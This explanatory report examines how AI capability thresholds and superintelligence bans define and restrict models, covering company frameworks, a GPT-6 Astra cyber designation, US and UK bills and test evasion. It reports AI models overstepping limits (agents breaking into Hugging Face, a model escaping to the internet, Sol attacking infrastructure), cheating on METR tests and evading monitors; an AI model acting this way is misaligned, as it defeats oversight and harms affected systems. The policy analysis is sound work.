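| OpenAI's framework | Named abilities at a High or Critical level | OpenAI, with outside testers when it chooses | Trigger at High; temporary ceiling at Critical, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
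| Anthropic's framework | Named abilities, which version 2.2 tied to "AI Safety Levels" | Anthropic | Trigger; version 3.0 dropped the earlier pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and loss of control | Google DeepMind | Trigger for stronger security and other safeguards |

None of the four laws makes it illegal to build or release a model because of a test score. OpenAI's framework comes closest to such a ban, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI can lift the restriction by writing a standard and meeting it.

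The laws also don't specify how developers should do the measuring. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's Act by signing its Code of Practice, which calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term. A regulator might therefore receive risk assessments of two similar models and have no agreed way to decide which assessment is better.

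### What happened when GPT-6 Astra crossed the line

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

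The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which applied to internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the company's new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown that the framework required.

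OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that revision as future work. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that a model had reached that level and was writing the missing standards as it went.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks for the latest models intended for release. It did so partly because of the threshold and partly to secure its training environments after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in that incident. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI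 also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the score was less decisive than it looked because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

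Expert-led tests came closer to the definition. OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it the source code and standard tools, but no expert hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

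Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra performed better than GPT-5.6 Sol but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold. It chose the more cautious classification, probably more easily because a Critical designation didn't stop it from releasing the model.

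On 3 September, two days after the designation, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

So crossing the threshold delayed parts of the model's development and kept most users from its strongest cyber abilities, but did not prevent its release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the released version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, and a wider group of defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

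The exclusion therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring were supposed to catch what the model let through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these measures could also slow or stop legitimate users' tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

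### Pauses that a capability threshold didn't cause

OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for longer. It shelved a planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

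Testers were assessing the model's alignment, or what it tended to do, rather than the most it could do, so this wasn't a capability ceiling. The original Astra had done well on a similar test before its release. In a cybersecurity simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. A model can therefore cross the Critical capability line and still be released to the public, while a later one is withheld because of its behaviour.

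The broadest halt of the year came after a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's capability thresholds contributed to the delays in August, but it made its most restrictive decisions in response to what its models had done.

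A company can easily remove a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did. Version 2.2 of its framework committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026).

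The reasoning behind such a change is that if one company stops and a less careful rival carries on, the dangerous model exists anyway and the careful company has less influence. But every company in the race can reason the same way, so a pledge that depends on having a lead stops holding when competition is closest. OpenAI's framework has a milder version of this exception, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

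### An independent grading of company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, which are based on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores.

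Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The industry as a whole was weakest at risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards in advance, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate shows that a company can produce such a figure, but the figure means less without a pass mark the company committed to beforehand.

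OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for commitments to stop development if safeguards proved inadequate. Meta's commitment, however, applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not be covered if a rival already offered the same ability. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, before it dropped its pledge, so its one-point lead over OpenAI is a poor guide to how the two companies compare now.

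A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because SaferAI graded documents and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set much too high. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which ranked third. Other graders, using different evidence, ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta. The safest conclusion is that outsiders can't predict from most of these documents what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

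### Arguments for thresholds, and their problems

Supporters of capability thresholds say that these thresholds track danger better than training computation does and are easier to apply than estimates of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls them an effective compromise between the two. But it acknowledges that capability alone can miss how people will use a system. The same model is more dangerous if attackers are better funded or the developer publishes its weights. SaferAI found that 10 of the 12 companies did little or nothing to track such changes.

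Capability is also hard to measure, though easier than risk. Test scores can badly understate what a model can do, and even good tests stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for High cyber capability because its models had become too good at them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests described above. For the Critical level in biology, it wrote that it was difficult to set an indicative threshold for three of its new tests. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set preliminary figures, which look precise but took considerable judgement to choose.

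Another argument is that a threshold set in advance stops a company from lowering its standards when a valuable model is ready for release. This works only if the threshold is clear and the company can't easily change it. A critique of the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. xAI published specific thresholds in a draft, released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and then left them out of its final framework. A law could prevent this by setting the thresholds, but legislators would then have to choose the tests and keep them up to date.

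The strongest practical argument for triggers is that they let people keep the benefits of a capable model. Finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and OpenAI states in its framework that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability. Defenders can use Astra, for example, while most people can't get its help with exploits. But this approach requires safeguards to improve as fast as models do. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests, but that monitors had a harder time detecting misbehaviour from its written reasoning. This suggests that one of the safeguards on which Astra's release depended is becoming less reliable. The monitoring results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted.

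Finally, thresholds concentrate effort on a few serious dangers and leave harmless models alone, but they cover only dangers already listed. A model with an unexpected dangerous ability could pass every test in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category that it studies but doesn't track in the same way. SaferAI gave every company 10% or less for its plans to find kinds of risk not yet identified.

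## How prohibitions define the models they forbid

A ban on a class of AI models needs a definition that developers can apply before they build a model and courts can apply afterwards. Legislators can define the class by the models' overall ability compared with people's, their capacity for harm, how developers make them, or their purpose. Two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, combine several of these approaches. The European Union's existing AI bans rely mostly on purpose.

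A ban on "superintelligence" has to define the word, because its meaning varies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual meaning as theoretical AI that would surpass both current models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. President Trump uses the word more broadly. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he announced in September that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a usage that would cover even a spam filter.

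### Comparing a model with people

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. The bill had no number when they unveiled it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

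The sponsors' description of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, gave one definition at the start of the month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet published the full text. Their release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gave a different definition.

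| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Modification | Includes a system that someone "can easily" modify to reach the standard | No mention |
| Power to do harm | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing the federal government" |

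Suppose a regulator lists 20 domains, such as law, medicine and programming, and finds that a model outperforms people in eight, equals them in four and falls short in eight. The early wording would probably cover the model, because it matches or exceeds people in 12 domains, which is arguably a broad range. The model would not meet the comparison in the later wording, because it exceeds people in only eight domains, fewer than half.

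The answer also depends on which people the regulator compares models with, and neither wording specifies them. Many chatbots already on sale can translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write code at least as well as an ordinary adult. If ordinary adults are the standard, the early wording could cover every current frontier model and many cheaper ones, while the later wording might cover the strongest of them.

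If specialists are the standard, results vary even within a single field. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra beat the expert standard for virology troubleshooting but missed the one for correcting published lab protocols. Astra's status would be disputed under the early wording. It would be more likely to fall outside the later one, because its developer could point to each domain where good specialists still did as well or better. If the standard were the best human in every domain, probably no existing model would meet either definition.

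S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill, applies "match or exceed" to AGI rather than superintelligence, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act uses the phrase in describing artificial superintelligence, but also mentions long periods of autonomous operation and the potential to escape human control through self-modification, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. As first summarized, the Sanders-Casar bill would therefore have banned systems that S. 2604 calls AGI. The change to "exceeds" brought the bill's description closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

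Without the clause on modification, a developer could stop just short of the forbidden level and leave the last step to its customers. But how easily someone can modify a model depends on what techniques people know. A commenter on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early version of o1, university researchers could add the same kind of reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. Under a rule about easy modification, a discovery like this could make somebody else's finished model unlawful. The press release of 23 September omits the clause from its one-sentence definition, but the bill may still include it.

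*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office and also dated 3 September, gives a third version, which extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", even if they are otherwise limited. The summary from the same month instead has the new agency supervise the removal of such abilities, so a developer that can remove them could keep its model rather than have to abandon it.

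### Defining a model by its power to do harm

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes no comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published it on 7 September 2026, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it the next day. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government, and few such bills become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government doesn't consider the bill the "right approach" but hasn't ruled out narrower measures on national security.

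Under section 3 of the May 2026 draft, a system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously harm the country's security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the same definition from the bill Sobel introduced, with "capability" in place of the draft's "capabilities".

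A prosecutor would have to show that the system could seriously damage national security because of its power over the authorities. A model that outperformed every living mathematician would be lawful if it had no such power, while a much narrower program could be unlawful if it could disable police communications across the country. The term "AI system" excludes little because the draft applies it to any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify.

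The verbs in section 3 differ greatly in strength. Only an extraordinary system could neutralise the armed forces, whereas criminals already circumvent the police with encrypted phones. Ordinary software falls outside the definition mainly because the definition requires serious damage to national security.

Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act alone, so a system directed by hackers might qualify if its abilities let them defeat the authorities. Another ControlAI definition, in the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, does mention autonomy. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "and" suggests that a system must have all three abilities, which would make this definition narrower.

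It's hard to say whether any existing model meets section 3. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took full control of a well-protected operating system, and the police and intelligence services depend on similar software. But breaking into one machine falls far short of damaging national security by overcoming the authorities, and testers can't let a model attack the state to find out whether it could do that.

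The later version of the US bill's harm clause sets a higher threshold, because a system that could cripple the police in one country might be unable to disempower humanity. The word "undermining" in the early summary would have lowered the threshold considerably, since a model able to run an effective disinformation campaign might undermine the US government without having any chance of overthrowing it.

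### Whether a ban on an outcome acts too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that regulation has to work before the harm occurs, and that a rule defining the class by outcome alone can't take effect until the outcome has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

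That argument is decisive against a rule that requires the harm to have occurred, but neither of the 2026 bills requires this. The UK draft covers a system that "can" cause serious damage, and the US definitions refer to "sufficient capabilities". Laws often address dangers that haven't yet materialised, as when they forbid people to keep explosives at home. It is still difficult to prove that a system is capable of the harm. A chemist can test an explosive by detonating a small sample, but there is no comparable small-scale test of the ability to overthrow a government.

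The lawyer proposes banning precursors, the measurable capabilities or conditions that make the catastrophe possible, and holding developers liable regardless of intent. The lawyer bases this on nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These thresholds are less like bans than the lawyer suggests, and most are what AI regulation would call triggers. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the quantities of nuclear material to plan inspections, and countries may lawfully hold more under its supervision. The missile figures come from export guidelines.

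Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, whereas the capabilities the lawyer suggests AI law might use, purely as examples, have no agreed unit. They are autonomous replication, scalable acquisition of resources and systematic deception. Replacing "could cause extinction" with "can deceive systematically" could let a rule take effect earlier, but the legislature would still need a test for deception and a level at which the ban applies.

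### Banning what leads towards superintelligence

Both bills restrict superintelligence and its precursors. Roll Call reports that the US bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, and OpenAI already treats Astra as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Unless the bill sets a threshold for each characteristic, its precursor ban could cover far more models than its ban on superintelligence.

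The UK draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and is stricter with some than others. The Home Secretary would specify the items in each category by regulation, but the draft requires certain items to be included from the start.

| Precursor | Meaning | Items that the Home Secretary must include | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to a process contributing to superintelligence | Computing capacity built mainly for AI | Designated suppliers must record who receives it, how much they receive and, where known, why |
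| Skill | An ability whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer | Cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, development of high-risk technology | Developers must take prescribed precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally pursue it |

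The draft defines the skills more carefully than the public descriptions of the US bill do. A system has a skill only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning that people don't meaningfully direct or control the important steps. The skill of manipulation covers getting people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm, or that run materially against public safety, public health or national security. It excludes getting them to express an opinion or do anything else that the right to free expression protects. A model that could talk people into injuring themselves might therefore have this skill, but persuading a million people to hold a different view on taxes would not be enough.

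The prohibition on developing superintelligence also covers work designed to help others develop it, and the draft counts any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four listed skills as such help. A company could therefore break the law by building a model that is a large enough advance in one of these skills, even if the model is nowhere near superintelligence under section 3.

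Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI capabilities would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Home Secretary may prescribe evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators by regulation, but courts would treat the results as evidence, "not conclusive evidence". A company whose model scored just below a threshold could still face prosecution on other evidence, and one whose model scored above it could argue that the test was misleading.

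This is a capability threshold inside a class prohibition, though an unusual one, since it measures change instead of a fixed level. Section 13 refers to an increase in "the AI system's" capacity, which makes sense when a developer keeps training a system it already has. It's less clear what to compare a new model with. A developer might propose its rivals' current products, so that catching up with them wouldn't count as an improvement. A prosecutor might propose the same model before training, when it could do nothing, so that almost any ability would count. The draft doesn't set a baseline, though regulations could.

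### A better model for finding software flaws

Suppose a British company sells a model that finds flaws in software, and then trains a new one. On a test with 100 known flaws, the old model finds 40 and the new one finds 60.

Of the four listed skills, the relevant one is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently. Finding flaws isn't on the list, and a flaw is only a possible way in. If neither model can turn a flaw into a break-in without an expert directing the important steps, the company hasn't improved the listed skill. It would still have duties, because the regulations must require developers to identify and manage abilities likely to carry over into a listed skill, and flaw-finding is an obvious candidate.

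Suppose testers give each model a set of 50 practice networks and no guidance. The old model breaks into two of them and the new one into 15. Under the draft, providing only resources or access doesn't count as meaningful control, so both models have the skill to some degree. Most experts would probably consider a rise from 4% to 30% meaningful. If the regulations treated a rise of ten percentage points as evidence of material improvement, the company could still have an expert argue that the practice networks were unrealistically weak.

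Selling the new model only to people who defend networks wouldn't change its classification, because the skill is defined by what the system can do, regardless of who its customers are. If the company deliberately made the model better at breaking in, it couldn't defend itself by saying that it intended some benefit, since the draft rules out that defence. If the improvement was a side effect of training for defensive work, the question would be whether the company had been reckless. The draft presumes a substantial risk once a material improvement has occurred, and a court would then look at the care the company took.

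The draft would probably allow a model that is better at finding flaws but relies on human experts for the break-ins, provided the company took the prescribed precautions. It would probably forbid a deliberate attempt to train a version of Astra that is substantially better at writing and using exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a web browser without expert hints, which closely fits the draft's idea of independence.

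### Defining a model by how developers make it

The UK draft's ban on automated AI research depends on how the research is done. It applies when AI systems do a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy", meaning that they determine or materially influence the research goals, designs or methods without a person having specified or approved these before each important stage.

A researcher could therefore approve an experiment and leave an AI agent to write the code and run it. If the agent then chose and ran its own series of experiments overnight, the company might be breaking the law, even though the model was the same. Casar, however, says in the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate that the US bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If the bill follows that description, the model itself would be unlawful once it had that ability, even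 if nobody had used it for research.

The British version is easier to check because inspectors could read the approval records without measuring what the model can do. But they might not learn much from the records if a researcher approved every proposal without reading it. The draft excludes "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four skills, but not in its definition of material autonomy, so a company could argue that even careless approval keeps its research lawful.

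A limit on hardware is even simpler to check, because an inspector can count chips. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. The lawyer worries that officials who lack a good definition of dangerous capabilities will limit computation merely because it's measurable, and that companies will then design their systems around the limit.

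### Defining a model by its purpose

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices, most of which have little to do with how powerful a system is. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* lists them, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crime solely from a person's profile, building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions and cause harm. Whether a practice is banned can also depend on the setting. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety uses.

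Article 5 applies when someone puts a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, but it doesn't forbid development. The lawyer considers this a serious gap. The lawyer also says the bans take effect only after deployment, once the harm is measurable, but this isn't true of all of them. The ban on scraping faces, for instance, contains no condition about harm. Still, leaving out development would matter a great deal in a ban on superintelligence, because supporters of such a ban fear that people could lose control of a system before anyone sells it.

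A ban based on purpose does little to restrict general-purpose models. This matters especially for sexual images, because an ordinary image generator may be able to produce them even though nobody designed it to. The EU's new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

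Legislators who want to ban AI systems that undress people in photographs have three main ways to define them. A definition based on purpose covers an app that its maker advertises for this use, but not the general-purpose model that the app relies on. A definition based on output covers every model that can produce such images, which could include most good image generators. Legislators can also forbid any model whose developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent these images. The developer can then make a general-purpose model lawful by adding safeguards, though users may be able to remove them if the developer has published the weights.

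A definition based on missing safeguards works much like OpenAI's treatment of Astra. The company left Astra's dangerous ability in place but blocked most users from it. ControlAI's draft rejects that approach for superintelligence. Under the draft, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligent system rather than prevent its development. Filters can help against a user who wants forbidden pictures, but they offer less assurance against a system that could get around its own safeguards.

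### Whether a vague definition is good enough

Courts regularly apply vague terms, such as when they decide whether a driver was careless or whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. TsviBT, another LessWrong writer, has asked why a definition of AGI would need to be more precise. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one about AGI. The lawyer also expects a ban on AGI to resemble product-safety law, with fines that companies treat as a business cost, and estimates that multinationals avoid perhaps 80% of a tax by staying just within the letter of the law.

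The 2026 bills weaken part of this answer because both include prison sentences, which give executives a strong reason to stay well away from an uncertain line. But criminal penalties also make vagueness harder to defend. People should be able to know in advance what is a crime, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for that. "Most domains" would be easy to challenge if Congress never specified the domains or the people used for comparison.

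A rule can take effect before harm occurs without being precise. The lawyer's example of early regulation is the EU's data protection law, under which a company can be fined for failing to take adequate security measures even if nobody has broken in. "Adequate" is vague, but regulators can apply it because they have guidance and past cases, and because experts broadly agree on what good security looks like. The UK draft also relies on expert judgment, since its standard is what an evaluator would consider a meaningful improvement. It is much less certain that AI evaluators agree enough to make that standard predictable.

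A precise definition can also fail. In the discussion below the post, the lawyer praised the former US ban on assault weapons for listing particular models, features and magazine sizes. Another commenter replied that much of the list was about appearance. The ban left powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles legal and, in the commenter's view, largely failed to reduce gun violence. An AI law could fail in the same way if it set an exact limit on something that was easy to count but had little to do with the danger.

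That commenter would combine a list of forbidden activities with a general ban on any new way of building superintelligence that the list missed. The lawyer doubts that this would hold up, because company lawyers would try to exploit any gaps in the final text. The UK draft nonetheless has roughly this structure. It lists four skills under a general ban on helping to develop superintelligence, and the Home Secretary can extend the list with Parliament's approval. If researchers found a new route that was not yet on the list, prosecutors would have to rely on the general ban and persuade a court that the work led towards a system matching section 3.

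## Evasion of tests and of definitions

A developer that wants to release an excluded model without openly breaking the law can evade a capability threshold by getting a low score on the test, or a class prohibition by building a model that falls just outside the definition. A ban on superintelligence that defines it by ability is open to both methods, because officials have to test a system to decide whether it fits the definition. Evasion differs from lawfully switching to a product that the law leaves alone, because the developer still builds what lawmakers wanted to exclude while appearing to comply.

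### Diesel engines that ran clean on the test

US law limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) a diesel engine may emit, because NOx helps form harmful ozone. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test before selling an engine. The test checked emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, then averaged them, according to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving.

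The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the manufacturers of programming their engines' computers to pass this test and then save fuel on the highway in a way that emitted more NOx. In the agency's example, reported in Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*, an engine given a five-minute test would run cleanly for five minutes and start emitting illegal levels soon after. According to the EPA, seven companies sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the NOx limit then in force.

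Coglianese and Nash summarize their long study of the case, *The Law of the Test* (2017), in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. They put the excess NOx emissions at more than a million tons and cite an estimate that this was like adding 65 million cars a year to the roads. They say the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The companies settled in October 1998. EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* lists $83.4 million in civil penalties, then the largest in environmental law, and total costs of more than $1 billion. The companies also had to meet the stricter 2004 emission standards by October 2002, 15 months early.

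The EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) later required manufacturers to measure the exhaust of heavy diesel vehicles on the road with portable equipment, starting with the 2007 model year. Engines in use could emit no more than 1.5 times their certified level, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101*. But the laboratory test still left out long idling and very light loads, when the emission controls can cool below about 200°C and stop working properly.

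The road-testing rule applied to heavy vehicles, and Volkswagen used much the same trick in passenger cars for nearly seven years. AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* describes how the company's software detected when a car was being tested and switched on a device that traps NOx, then switched it off on the road, where the cars emitted more than 40 times the legal standard. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

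The EPA had already banned "defeat devices," and truck makers had been accused of using them. The ban made Volkswagen's software illegal but didn't help anyone find it.

### When performance standards work

Coglianese argues that a firm can use the freedom a performance standard gives it to find methods that pass the test but defeat its purpose. He and Nash conclude that such standards "can only be as effective as the tests that regulators devise".

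A firm can pass a test without cheating and still release a dangerous product. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes early US airbag rules, which used crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers met the standard, but their airbags deployed with enough force to endanger children and smaller adults. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes. Similarly, an AI developer could honestly pass a test that covered only English-language requests and release a model that was dangerous in other languages.

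Coglianese (2017) doesn't want governments to give up performance standards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, he finds them riskiest where regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Where regulators can do all three, and keep looking for ways firms might get around the test, the flexibility of these standards can make regulation cheaper without losing its benefits. He also accepts that firms can game any kind of rule. Most of his examples are failures, and he says researchers have produced little evidence on how performance standards do in general, so his cases are better evidence of how these standards fail than of how often they fail.

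Car emissions meet his conditions fairly well, since an outsider can measure NOx in standard units on a public road. AI capability has no comparable unit, and a company that hosts a model on its own servers sees far more of how people use it than any outsider does. An AI regulator would therefore find it harder to run an equivalent of the road test that exposed Volkswagen.

### One model, three scores

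In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

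| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a law set a ceiling of 16 hours, about the longest horizon that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Sol would be lawful if cheating counted as failure and unlawful under either of the other estimates. Even with the standard method, the confidence interval includes values on both sides of the ceiling.

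A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it could do the work. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is also an ability, and it matters a great deal if the law is about cyberattacks. A legislature that sets a threshold score would have to decide how to count attempts to cheat. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside tester relied partly on the developer's figures to reach it.

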